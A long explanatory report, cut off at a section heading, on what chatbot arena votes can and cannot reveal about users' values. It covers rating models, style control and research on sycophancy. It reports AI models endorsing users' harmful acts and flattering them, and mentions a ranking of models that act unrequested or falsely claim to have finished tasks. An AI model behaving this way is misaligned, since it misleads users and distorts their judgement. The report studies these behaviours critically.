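# What chatbot preference votes and usage data reveal about users' values

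## What is a chatbot preference vote, and why might it not show a value?

A chatbot preference vote is a person's choice between two AI models' answers to the same prompt. Several websites use these votes to rank models publicly. Developers follow the rankings closely and also train models on this kind of comparison. Voters ask their own questions and can prefer an answer for any reason, but the vote is a single click that doesn't record the reason. It might reflect what the voter wants from AI on matters where people disagree, such as which requests a model should refuse, whether it should take a side in a political argument, or whether it should give users bad news they did not ask for. But people also vote for an answer because it is correct, well laid out, long, or kind to them.

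The best-known of these websites, Arena, began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026, according to Arena's news page. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* (June 2026) that the site had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. Other sites with the same design, such as the French Compar:IA, are also called arenas.

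One comparison, or "battle", starts when a user types a prompt. The site picks two models, passes the prompt to both and shows the two answers without the models' names. The user reads them and can continue the conversation with the same pair before choosing. After the user votes, the site reveals both names and draws a new pair for the next prompt (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*). According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes that users cast before they see the names count towards the ranking. Users can also pick two named models and compare them, but those votes don't count. *Chatbot Arena*, the founders' paper (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), describes a further precaution, a keyword filter that removes conversations that mention a model or company name. So a vote should not directly reflect the maker's reputation, though a practised user may well recognise a model's style.

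In the data that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so the typical vote rested on one question and one pair of answers. That is enough to judge whether an answer is clear, but it is weak evidence about conduct that only shows over time, such as whether a model gives in when the user insists on something false.

In this report, "model values" means how a model consistently behaves, across many prompts, on matters open to dispute, such as what it refuses, whether it takes sides and whether it tells users unwelcome truths. This definition leaves open whether a model has values in the way a person does.

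Two answers to the same prompt can differ in their values or in other ways. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that then ran the site, reproduces a user's question about how to balance freedom of speech against the need for a world without constant distraction and misinformation. If one answer recommends that platforms take down false posts and the other sets out the main positions but declines to choose, they differ in values. If one is a bulleted list under bold headings and the other is in paragraphs, they differ in style. If one runs to 200 words and the other to 900, they differ in length. An opening line that compliments the user on a profound question is flattery. If one answer describes a court ruling correctly and the other contains an invented ruling, they differ in capability.

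A model's habit of praising bad plans counts as one of its values, because it is the kind of contestable behavior the definition covers. But someone who votes for the flattering answer may simply have enjoyed it, without thinking that models ought to flatter. Votes on many other prompts have little to do with values. Another user in the same collection asked for five suggestions for writing software with fewer bugs, and it is hard to see how a vote between two such lists could bear on values.

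### From votes to ratings

One vote is weak evidence about anything, so arenas pool them. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise wins and losses into one rating per competitor. If *a* and *b* are the scores of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equivalently, the log-odds of a win for A (the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing) equal *a* − *b*. A computer then searches for the scores that make the votes people cast most probable.

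Leaderboards stretch these scores onto the scale that chess players know. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the Compar:IA votes, gives the convention: a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds. On that scale the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

For a gap of 100 points in A's favour, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56 and 1 / 1.56 is about 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the time. Neighbours on a leaderboard are often closer than that. In the table LMSYS published in December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 1217 and an earlier GPT-4 was rated 1153, so the newer model should win about 59% of the time.

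Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 50 points to every model's score changes no prediction, so *What Wins a Vote?* can set the average rating at 1000. The ratings therefore don't reflect conduct that all the models share, whether or not users value it. If every model on the site became twice as flattering, the ratings could stay the same. The interface that Chiang and colleagues describe had buttons for a tie and for "both are bad", but a formula based on differences can't record a judgment of the pair as a whole. LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss.

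Behind the formula is an idea from economics, random utility. Each answer has some utility for the voter, made up of a part that a researcher could in principle predict and a part that looks like noise, and the voter picks whichever answer has the higher total:

utility of an answer = predictable part + noise

If the noise terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the Bradley-Terry formula gives exactly the chance that A wins, with the predictable parts as the scores. Noise can come from reasons the analyst doesn't know about, not only from carelessness. TFResource's *Chapter 3 Utility-based Choice Theory*, a text on forecasting travel, gives the example of a commuter whose way of getting to work depends on whether relatives are visiting that day. The choice looks erratic only to an analyst who doesn't know about the relatives. Similarly, an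 analyst may not know that an arena voter is in a hurry, or is a lawyer who spots the invented ruling.

The noise also hides how people differ. Option A gets the same 60% win rate and overall rating whether everyone leans slightly towards it or three fifths of people always want it and the rest never do. The first seems plausible for the layout of a list, but the second is probably closer to the truth for taking sides in politics.

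Researchers can also write the predictable part in terms of an option's attributes. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), which is about running hospital emergency departments, does this with two outcomes per option. The ratio of the two fitted coefficients gives the weight of one outcome relative to the other. The same method would show how much weight a value has in a chatbot vote, if the data allowed it.

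### One win rate, many explanations

Take a pair of models in which A beats B in 60% of votes. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and the log-odds are 0.405. Now split that figure into the contributions of the ways in which A differs from B, leaving flattery and length under style to keep the sum short:

capability + style + values = 0.405

The numbers (0.405, 0, 0) fit if A is more capable and voters are indifferent to the rest. The numbers (0.6, 0.2, −0.395) also fit if A is a good deal more capable and somewhat better presented, and voters dislike its values, but not enough to stop choosing it. Infinitely many other sets fit, including (0, 0, 0.405), in which A wins on its values alone.

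Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that no amount of this data could separate the explanations. With 1,000 votes, the 95% margin of error around 0.405 is about 0.13 either way, and with a million it shrinks to 0.004. The total is then known almost perfectly, but there is still one equation with three unknowns. Adding more models to the leaderboard does not help either, because each new model adds one rating and three more terms to explain it.

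Software can hide the difficulty by printing an answer anyway. In a note on extending the Bradley-Terry formula to competitors with several parts, Arena adds a penalty on large coefficients, partly to guarantee a unique solution when the data alone might not give one. This is sensible, but applying a small penalty of the common sum-of-squares type to the example above gives 0.135 each for capability, style and values. These shares are equal only because of the penalty, not because of how anyone voted.

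The two explanations predict different results for votes that nobody has cast yet, so collecting those votes could help tell them apart. The table gives A's win rate under each explanation, first for the original pair and then for pairs with some of the differences removed.

| How A's answers differ from B's | If voters are indifferent to A's values | If voters dislike A's values |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, style and values | 60% | 60% |
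| Capability and style | 60% | 69% |
| Capability only | 60% | 65% |
| Values only | 50% | 40% |

The bottom row suggests the cleanest test, which is to compare two answers to the free-speech question that have the same facts, layout and length, but where one ends in a recommendation and the other leaves the choice to the reader. The log-odds of the vote then contain only the value term. Many values are hard to isolate this way, because a difference in what a model is willing to do also makes one answer more useful than the other. A refusal, for example, cannot contain the recipe, code or advice that the other answer provides.

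The alternative is to collect many pairs of answers that differ in various combinations of capability, style and values. If some pairs differ only in capability, others in capability and style, and others in all three, a regression can estimate each term by comparing the rows. In the right-hand column, the rise from 65% to 69% is the effect of style, and the drop from 69% to 60% is the effect of values. Arenas produce many such pairs, and leaderboards already use this variation to adjust for length and formatting. Choice experiments, a kind of survey, create it deliberately by randomly varying each option's attributes.

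Variety helps only if the traits vary separately, though. If the models that decline to take sides also write long, balanced, heavily structured answers, we can't tell even from a million votes which of these traits people were rewarding. Researchers also have to measure each trait, because the effect of any unmeasured trait stays in the model's own coefficient. *What Wins a Vote?* warns that this coefficient, even after the adjustment for presentation, "should not be read as pure skill". It isn't a pure measure of values either. The sum itself is also a simplification, because the same person may want bluntness about a contract and tact about a poem.

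In 2023, LMSYS had trouble interpreting its votes on two releases of GPT-4. The March release was rated 1201 and the June release 1152, which corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March release. LMSYS thought that the voters or their prompts might have changed over the summer, that the March release might have benefited from never facing newer competitors, or that people might really prefer it. The existing votes could not settle this because the March release was no longer on the site when the newer models arrived. LMSYS therefore put it back and paired it directly with the June release. After about 1,000 votes, it was still performing well, which counts against the first two explanations. The votes still did not show why people liked it. It may have been more capable, had a different writing style, or followed instructions more readily.

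Two other kinds of data come from ordinary use. Retention is whether a user continues a conversation or comes back later, and market share is the portion of users, usage or spending that goes to each chatbot. In some ways these are better evidence than a vote, because a person who renews a subscription has had months to find out whether the advice was any good. But that person may also be influenced by the brand, the price, having found the app already on the phone, or the nuisance of leaving behind a year of saved conversations. Each measure combines these influences into a single number, which doesn't show how much each one mattered.

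### Do choices reveal values at all?

The value term measures how much a model's behavior on contestable matters raises or lowers its chance of being chosen. Whether even a perfect estimate of it would show what people value depends on how choice, preference and value are related, and disagreement about that predates chatbots.

Arena's founders take an optimistic view. On its *Careers* page, the company argues that aligning AI with "human value" requires measuring its impact on people in the real world, though "human value" could mean usefulness as easily as ethics. Angelopoulos is clearer. He tells voters that they are "guiding AI towards your values" and likens voting on the site to taking part in a democracy. This view has a serious argument behind it. Chiang and colleagues point out that fixed tests miss open-ended use, and that for many tasks a definitive right answer is hard or even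 impossible to establish. For example, nobody has an answer key for whether a chatbot should take a side on free speech, and a committee that wrote one would be substituting its own values for the public's.

The argument also has a precedent in economics. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed that economists should work from what consumers choose, without appealing to what goes on in their heads. This approach became known as revealed preference. Part of its appeal is that people can easily tell a survey they admire frank criticism, whether or not they do. A voter who has just received frank criticism of their own short story is in a better position to judge whether they admire it.

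In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing something they believe will leave them worse off than an available alternative because they think it is right. An economist who treats every choice as evidence of what benefits the chooser will misread such people. Arena votes can be misread in the same way. One user might vote for a refusal on principle despite wanting the answer. Another might vote for the more entertaining of two replies but be dismayed to see a child receive it. A researcher who sees only the votes cannot tell which user acted on principle and which on enjoyment.

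Sen later pointed out that a choice can depend on what else is on the menu. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would gladly take one if there were two. The guest likes apples just as much in both cases, but taking the last one leaves none for anyone else. A vote in a battle could similarly depend on the other answer. The same mild warning may seem preachy beside an answer that just helps, and responsible beside one that ignores an obvious danger. Bradley-Terry gives each model one score against all opponents, so it would average out an effect like this.

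In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend this debate to AI. They criticise what they call a preferentist approach, which treats human preferences as what values consist of, as the way to learn about values, or as the standard for how an AI system ought to act. Proponents of the approach admit to problems such as conflicting, anti-social and changing preferences, and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more fundamentally that a preference for one answer over another omits the reason for it, which might be any of several different values, such as honesty, consideration or fairness. A single rating also places everything on one scale, but some values may have no common scale on which they can be traded off. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards that suit their social role, such as that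 of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

Votes still have some value as evidence. Sen's argument is compatible with learning from people's choices if we also ask about their reasons, and agreed standards for an assistant would presumably have to take some account of how people respond to it. The objections weaken the comparison with democracy more. A citizen voting in an election knows that the result will bind other people and has usually heard some argument about it, while an arena user is judging an answer to a private question. Arena's votes are also not enough to support its thesis. The impact of advice on a person includes whether it was true and whether following it did any good, and users vote before they know either. Taken literally, the thesis is a better argument for following users over months than for asking them which answer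 they liked.

Arena has begun to rank some conduct separately. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), describes an alignment ranking that the company added this year. It covers whether models take actions the user did not request, misattribute statements or facts, or claim to have finished a task when they have not. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. But hardly anyone would defend the failings it covers, so the ranking does not address questions on which users disagree, such as whether a chatbot should take sides about free speech.

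## How does a leaderboard adjust for length and formatting?

Style is the easiest of the three parts of a vote to measure, because a program can count an answer's words and headings without judging whether the answer is right or wise. In a method called style control, several arenas use these counts to estimate how much style contributes to winning, then rate the models as if their answers had all been equally long and equally formatted. If this works, it rules out length and formatting as the explanation when a model with distinctive values wins. But some values also affect an answer's length and layout, so the adjustment can remove part of the preference for those values.

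### Putting style into the regression

The standard method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post. It starts by measuring each answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counting its headings, list items and bold passages. Models produce the last three with markdown, plain-text symbols that the site displays as formatting.

For each battle and each count, the analyst then works out a relative difference:

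(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

LMSYS divides the difference in length by the two answers' combined length because 20 extra tokens double a 20-token answer but hardly change a 500-token one. The relative difference is 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, and 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS also rescales each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly a typical gap between two answers on the site.

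The four differences go into the Bradley-Terry regression next to the models' scores, *a* and *b*:

log-odds that A wins = (*a* − *b*) + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × heading difference + γ₃ × list difference + γ₄ × bold difference

The computer estimates the model scores and the four style coefficients (the γs) together. When two answers match in length and formatting, the differences are all zero and only *a* − *b* remains. The adjusted ratings therefore estimate how often one model would beat another if their answers matched in these four respects.

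Suppose a verbose model, V, usually writes 750 tokens where a terse one, T, writes 450. The relative difference is 300 / 1,200, or 0.25. Let that also be the standard deviation across the site, so that V's usual lead in length counts as one unit, and ignore formatting. The votes between them might look like this:

| V's length | T's length | Length difference | V's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 750 | −1 | 43% |
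| 600 | 600 | 0 | 49% |
| 750 | 450 | 1 | 55% |
| 900 | 300 | 2 | 61% |

Each step down the table adds 0.25 to the log-odds, so the length coefficient is 0.25. In the usual case V wins 55% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.20 and a lead of 35 rating points. Subtracting the 0.25 due to length leaves −0.05 for the models themselves, which puts V about 9 points behind.

The regression can do this only because V sometimes writes less than T. If V never did, there would be no battles of equal length, and the result would depend on assuming that length affects V's votes the same way it affects other models' votes.

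LMSYS took the approach from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to correct an AI judge's preference for long answers. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 model compares other models' answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. The same version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible. With length control, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust for style, so its ranking reflected people's raw votes. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the AI judge liked length more than people did. It does not prove that length control improves rankings in general, as people sometimes assume, because people may also like length too much.

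LMSYS treats length as a confounder, an outside influence that distorts the comparison between models, while Dubois and colleagues treat it as a mediator, a step on the path from the model to the vote. The second description seems right to me for a chatbot's answer, because the model determines its length. An adjusted rating therefore describes a hypothetical version of the model that writes at a different length and might leave something out.

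### How the rankings moved

In the 2024 votes, length had a coefficient of 0.249, so one extra unit of length raised the odds of winning by about 28%. Lists, headings and bold had coefficients of only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting.

After the adjustment, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall but rose from 4th to 3rd on difficult prompts. These changes pleased many people who followed the leaderboard. The post opens with the question of why GPT-4o-mini did so well and Claude ranked so low, contrary to "anecdotal experience". Agreement with what people already believed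 is weak evidence for the adjustment, because those beliefs may be wrong or may concern something other than what voters want.

In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, calling this sentiment control. A Gemini model sorted each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive, and Arena added the tones and the number of emoji to the regression. With this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking a chatbot to insult them and rewarding it when it does so well. If so, adjusting for tone removes some of the credit for following instructions.

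Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival arena, a chat application that occasionally interrupts a conversation to ask the user to compare two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its opponent won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale also adjusted for loading time and found that people tended to prefer the slower answer. It guesses that users take a wait as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd place to 7th. This adjustment seems reasonable because hardly anyone wants to wait for its own sake, but a model may be slow because it is working the problem out.

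Analysts can add any measurable difference in this way, and their choice depends on what they regard as a distortion. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a term for each preference. The preference for the left is plainly a distortion. The preference for the same company might be one too, but it might also include a liking for how that company's models behave. One set of style effects also does not fit every use. In August 2025 Arena went back to unadjusted ratings for its web-search leaderboard after noticing that style worked differently there.

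### What the 2026 votes add

The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?*, covers 137,293 decisive votes (ties excluded) from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. It rates 116 models and measures more than the usual four features, including vocabulary variety, which is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words and barely depends on an answer's total length. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning are when each feature is one standard deviation higher, as the regression controls for more of the other features. All the figures control for which model wrote the answer.

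| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Most of the figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together, so a feature measured alone also picks up the effects of the others. In the last column, the figure for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. Bold and vocabulary variety hold up best, but even their effects on a single vote are modest. In an otherwise even contest, 19% higher odds mean a 54% chance of winning, and 11% higher odds mean a 53% chance. The full regression correctly predicts the winner of 64.2% of battles, compared with 63.5% using formatting alone,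 so individual votes must depend mostly on factors outside the regression.

The ranking still changes a great deal, because many models have similar ratings and each model's style is consistent across battles. With the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models move by ten places or more. The heavily formatted gpt-oss-120b falls 48 places and the more concise GPT-5.3 rises 43. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

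Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then asked people to vote between the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when the answers were close in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. They then applied Arena's form of style control, which has been its leaderboard's default view since May 2025. This narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten ratings from 365 points to 208. With a gap of 365 points, the best chatbot would beat the worst in about 89% of votes with the answers as written, compared with 77% if the answers had matched in style.

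Because the formula is the same, we can compare the coefficients with those from 2024, and they are quite different. In the first round of voting, lists had a coefficient of 0.294, bold 0.223 and length 0.169, so formatting mattered more than length. In a second round days later, after the agents had retrained their models, length rose to 0.394 and bold fell to about zero. Each round supplied only about a thousand votes or fewer for this estimate, so part of the change is noise. I would not treat any of these coefficients as a fixed fact about human taste, because they describe one set of voters comparing a particular set of models.

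The second round also shows that two models can tie on the adjusted rating even when people strongly prefer one of them as it actually writes. With style control, the best agent-trained model tied with NVIDIA's own chatbot, which served as a reference. When Huang and colleagues ran 65 extra battles between them, NVIDIA's model won 39 and lost 18. Some of those battles involved web search, which the ratings exclude, but the gap is unsurprising because NVIDIA's model also led clearly on the unadjusted ratings.

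### Bias, or a better answer?

A long answer may win because length impresses people, or because it contains a step, warning or example that the short one lacks. LMSYS acknowledged this ambiguity in 2024, citing reasoning problems, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and more likely to be correct. Style control removes a bias if voters mostly reward length itself, but it penalises models for being thorough if voters mostly reward completeness.

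Some of the Compar:IA results fit the idea that voters prefer longer answers because they are more complete. An extra standard deviation of length is associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones, as expected if the extra words fill gaps. The effect of formatting also varies by task, which it presumably wouldn't if voters simply liked decoration. Code blocks help on coding requests and hurt on writing tasks. Bold has a clear association with winning when people ask for advice or a summary, but the study detected none in translations, where bold has no obvious use.

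Another result points towards bias. In the full regression, bold is associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning in single-question conversations but only 3.1% higher odds in longer ones. People who have seen more of a model may rely less on how its answers look. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

The RSI Arena figures also suggest that length is more than a distraction. One agent's first model typically wrote 61 tokens and came last. After retraining, it typically wrote 508, and its adjusted rating rose from 207 points behind NVIDIA's model to 35 behind. If length were only a source of bias, the adjustment should have removed any gain from the extra words. The most likely explanation is that the early answers were too short to be useful (a fifth of them had fewer than 150 characters), although the agent also had three more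 days to improve the model in other ways. Across all ten models in the first round, the correlation between typical length and rating was 0.78 before the adjustment and still 0.72 after it.

The data in *What Wins a Vote?* don't support the main practical argument for adjusting, that it brings rankings closer to what models can do. If style mainly hid differences in capability, adjusted rankings should agree better with capability tests that involve no voters. On the broadest of the seven benchmarks compared, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 with formatting control and 0.635 with the full adjustment. Formatting control slightly lowered the correlation on all seven. This doesn't show that the adjustment does harm, because each comparison included only 10 to 38 models and every margin of error for formatting control included no change.

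Developers face the same problem with reward models, which predict the answers people will prefer and are used to train chatbots. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing length bias made the predictions less accurate overall and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes another such method, acknowledges that people often rate thorough answers higher and sometimes ask for length outright. However, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, even when they were no safer. A preference for longer answers can evidently reflect either a real benefit or a bias, and the mix probably varies with the kind of question.

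### When a value changes the length

The dispute so far is about quality. The problem is worse for values, because how a model handles contestable questions often affects the same length and formatting counts that style control adjusts for.

Refusals are the clearest case. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), models that had learned a fixed refusal used 17 words on average, while those that had learned to explain themselves used considerably more. The median answer on Compar:IA has 691 tokens. If a 20-token refusal wins 20% of the time against a full answer of 700 tokens, its log-odds of winning are −1.39. The relative difference in length is −0.94, and with the coefficient and standard deviation from the example of V and T, the length term is also −0.94. The regression therefore treats brevity as the reason for about two thirds of the voters' resistance to the refusal, and the adjusted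 scores imply that the refusal would win 39% of the time at equal length.

That 39% is hard to interpret, since nobody writes a bare refusal of 700 tokens. Voters may have objected to the missing answer rather than the brevity, but the refusing model gets the same compensation either way. Compared with the raw ranking, style control therefore tends to favour models that refuse briefly and to understate any penalty that voters place on refusing. Dubois and colleagues guarded against a deliberate version of this, in which a developer cuts off the answers that a model handles badly so that the length correction discounts its losses. They added a weak penalty on the length coefficient, so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length.

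The adjustment probably errs in the opposite direction for balanced answers. Setting out three positions on immigration usually takes more words than arguing for one, and often a list. If voters prefer an answer for its balance, the regression will attribute some of that preference to length and lists, and the even-handed model will lose rating points. I know of no measurement of how much longer balanced answers are, so I can only guess at the size of this effect. But in the Compar:IA votes, bold type was associated with 63.7% higher odds of winning on politics and government, the largest increase for any topic, compared with 22.3% across all topics. One possible reason is that bold type in political answers marks the names of the competing positions. The study cautions against reading much into the order of topics, because the smaller groups have wide margins of error.

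Sentiment control comes even closer to adjusting for a value. Arena told its classifier to ignore the content of the conversation and judge only the chatbot's manner, but the definition of a negative tone includes "mildly critical", and a very positive one is "highly encouraging". A model that tells users their business plan will fail is likely to be rated negative more often than one that encourages them. Adjusting for tone would then remove some of the penalty or reward for candour. LMSYS even suggested counting words associated with refusal as a possible style feature, and adjusting for that count would by definition remove a value from the ratings.

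Each model also has its own combination of style and values. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) could identify which chatbot had written an answer 73% of the time from the markdown alone. The regression needs style and values to vary separately, which they seldom do when each model's layout is so distinctive.

Even after a perfect adjustment for style, the rating would still combine capability and values. A model that rises 30 places under style control may have values that people like, or it may just be capable and terse.

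### Publishing both rankings

*What Wins a Vote?* recommends that arenas show the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, say what the adjustment removes, and treat the difference as a measure of how sensitive the ranking is to the adjustment. This seems right. The raw ranking shows which answers people picked, the adjusted one estimates which they would have picked if length and formatting had been equal, and neither is the one true ranking. If a model that often takes sides ranks near the top of both, its success doesn't depend on whether we adjust for length and formatting. If it is 2nd in one and 28th in the other, any claim about what its popularity shows about voters' values depends on whether we should adjust for style, which the votes can't settle. Adjusting for other features could also move the model above or below both positions.

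An experiment could partly settle how much length and formatting themselves affect votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown, and two years later *What Wins a Vote?* still names such a trial as the missing evidence. To test formatting, researchers could show some voters an answer with bold type and headings, show others the same words without them, and compare the win rates. Length is harder to test, especially in refusals, because making a refusal longer means giving reasons or suggesting an alternative, which changes what the user receives. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were substantially more satisfied with individual refusals that came with an explanation. An explanation is part of how the model treats the user, so no experiment could add one and change only the length.

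## Do voters favour flattering, confident or unsafe answers?

Style control corrects for visible traits such as layout. Flattery, misplaced confidence and unsafe advice are harder to correct for because the harm comes later, when the user acts on the answer. If people vote for these traits but would reject them after seeing the effects, a model's popularity is a poor guide to what its users value, and correcting for layout would not reveal the problem.

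In the 2023 paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues analysed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that they were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Agreement becomes sycophancy when it comes at the expense of truth or good advice.

### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is hard to spot in personal advice, where there is rarely a right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on this kind of question in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. *Science* published an expanded version in 2026. The prompts were 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as deceiving someone, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong.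 An AI judge recorded whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done.

Human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of the general requests, and the models' average was apparently 47 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the user on 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the harmful statements. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), an account of the published version, reports that the models endorsed users 49% more than people did. This also appears to be a gap in percentage points, because people's endorsement rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design, which would make a ratio meaningless.

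The percentages for the general requests and the harmful statements leave out answers that took no clear side. A typical model took a side on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so an endorsement rate of 47% means that it endorsed the act in roughly a tenth of all its answers to those statements.

Much of the sycophancy is mild. In one example from the study, which The Decoder reproduces, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors there should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

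Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to see how people respond. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a Reddit dispute and read one randomly chosen answer that either backed the user or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

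On seven-point scales, sycophancy raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 2.07 points in the imagined disputes and 1.03 points in their own. It lowered their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 1.34 and 0.49 points, respectively. Yet participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 0.64 and 0.46 points higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Stanford University describes the same pattern in the published version, which had more than 2,400 participants.

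The 0.46-point difference might translate into roughly 59% of votes for the sycophantic chatbot, ignoring ties. The margin of error implies that the quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a random participant who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than a random participant who had talked to the other one about 59% of the time. The share in an arena could be higher or lower, because each participant in the experiment met only one kind of chatbot, while an arena user sees both answers together and may find flattery more obvious beside a blunter reply.

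The experiments measured what participants said they would do, which is weaker evidence than whether they actually apologised. Nobody independently judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some who felt vindicated may have been right. But the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often than the other chatbot did, so participants who talked to it had less information for judging themselves.

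### Three readings of a vote for flattery

An arena user might vote for an answer that says they were right to skip their sister's wedding. They may simply want a chatbot to take their side, and would stand by that preference. They may want good advice and have mistaken this answer for the better-reasoned one. Or they may enjoy the support at first but, on reflection, wish they had received the other answer.

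Developers who train on these votes will get a more flattering model under all three readings. The risk became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o for being too flattering. But a vote is evidence of a user's values only if the user would stand by that vote. Some fairly simple experiments could help distinguish the readings, and the table shows what each one predicts for the flattering answer's advantage.

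| Change to the vote | People want flattery | People mistake it for quality | People want it only in the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the flattering answer | Little change | Advantage shrinks | Little change |
| Show the correct answer or an impartial verdict | Little change | Advantage shrinks | Little change |
| Ask again a week later, with no new information | Little change | Little change | Advantage shrinks |

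The label would need neutral wording, such as "this assistant had instructions to support the user", because "this answer flatters you" is close to an instruction to reject it. Waiting a week has a different problem. The sister may have stopped speaking to the user by then, so a changed vote could reflect what the user had learned about the consequences as well as any second thoughts. In either case, the result would probably support a mixture of explanations. If a flattering answer won 60% of votes without a label and 55% with one, the label would have removed about half of its advantage in log-odds, and the other explanations would have to account for the rest.

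Cheng and colleagues collected their ratings soon after the answer or conversation, so the ratings don't show whether participants later changed their minds. One result in the published version does support the idea that people mistake flattery for quality. Participants judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots to be objective equally often. The models seldom told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed, and the model replied that this seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Sentiment control looks at tone, so it would probably miss this kind of flattery.

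Equal ratings for objectivity don't prove that users would abandon the sycophantic chatbot if they recognised the flattery, though. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that users already know models flatter them, but don't realise that this makes them more self-centred and more morally dogmatic. Labelling answers as flattery might therefore change little unless the label also described this effect.

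### A false answer or none

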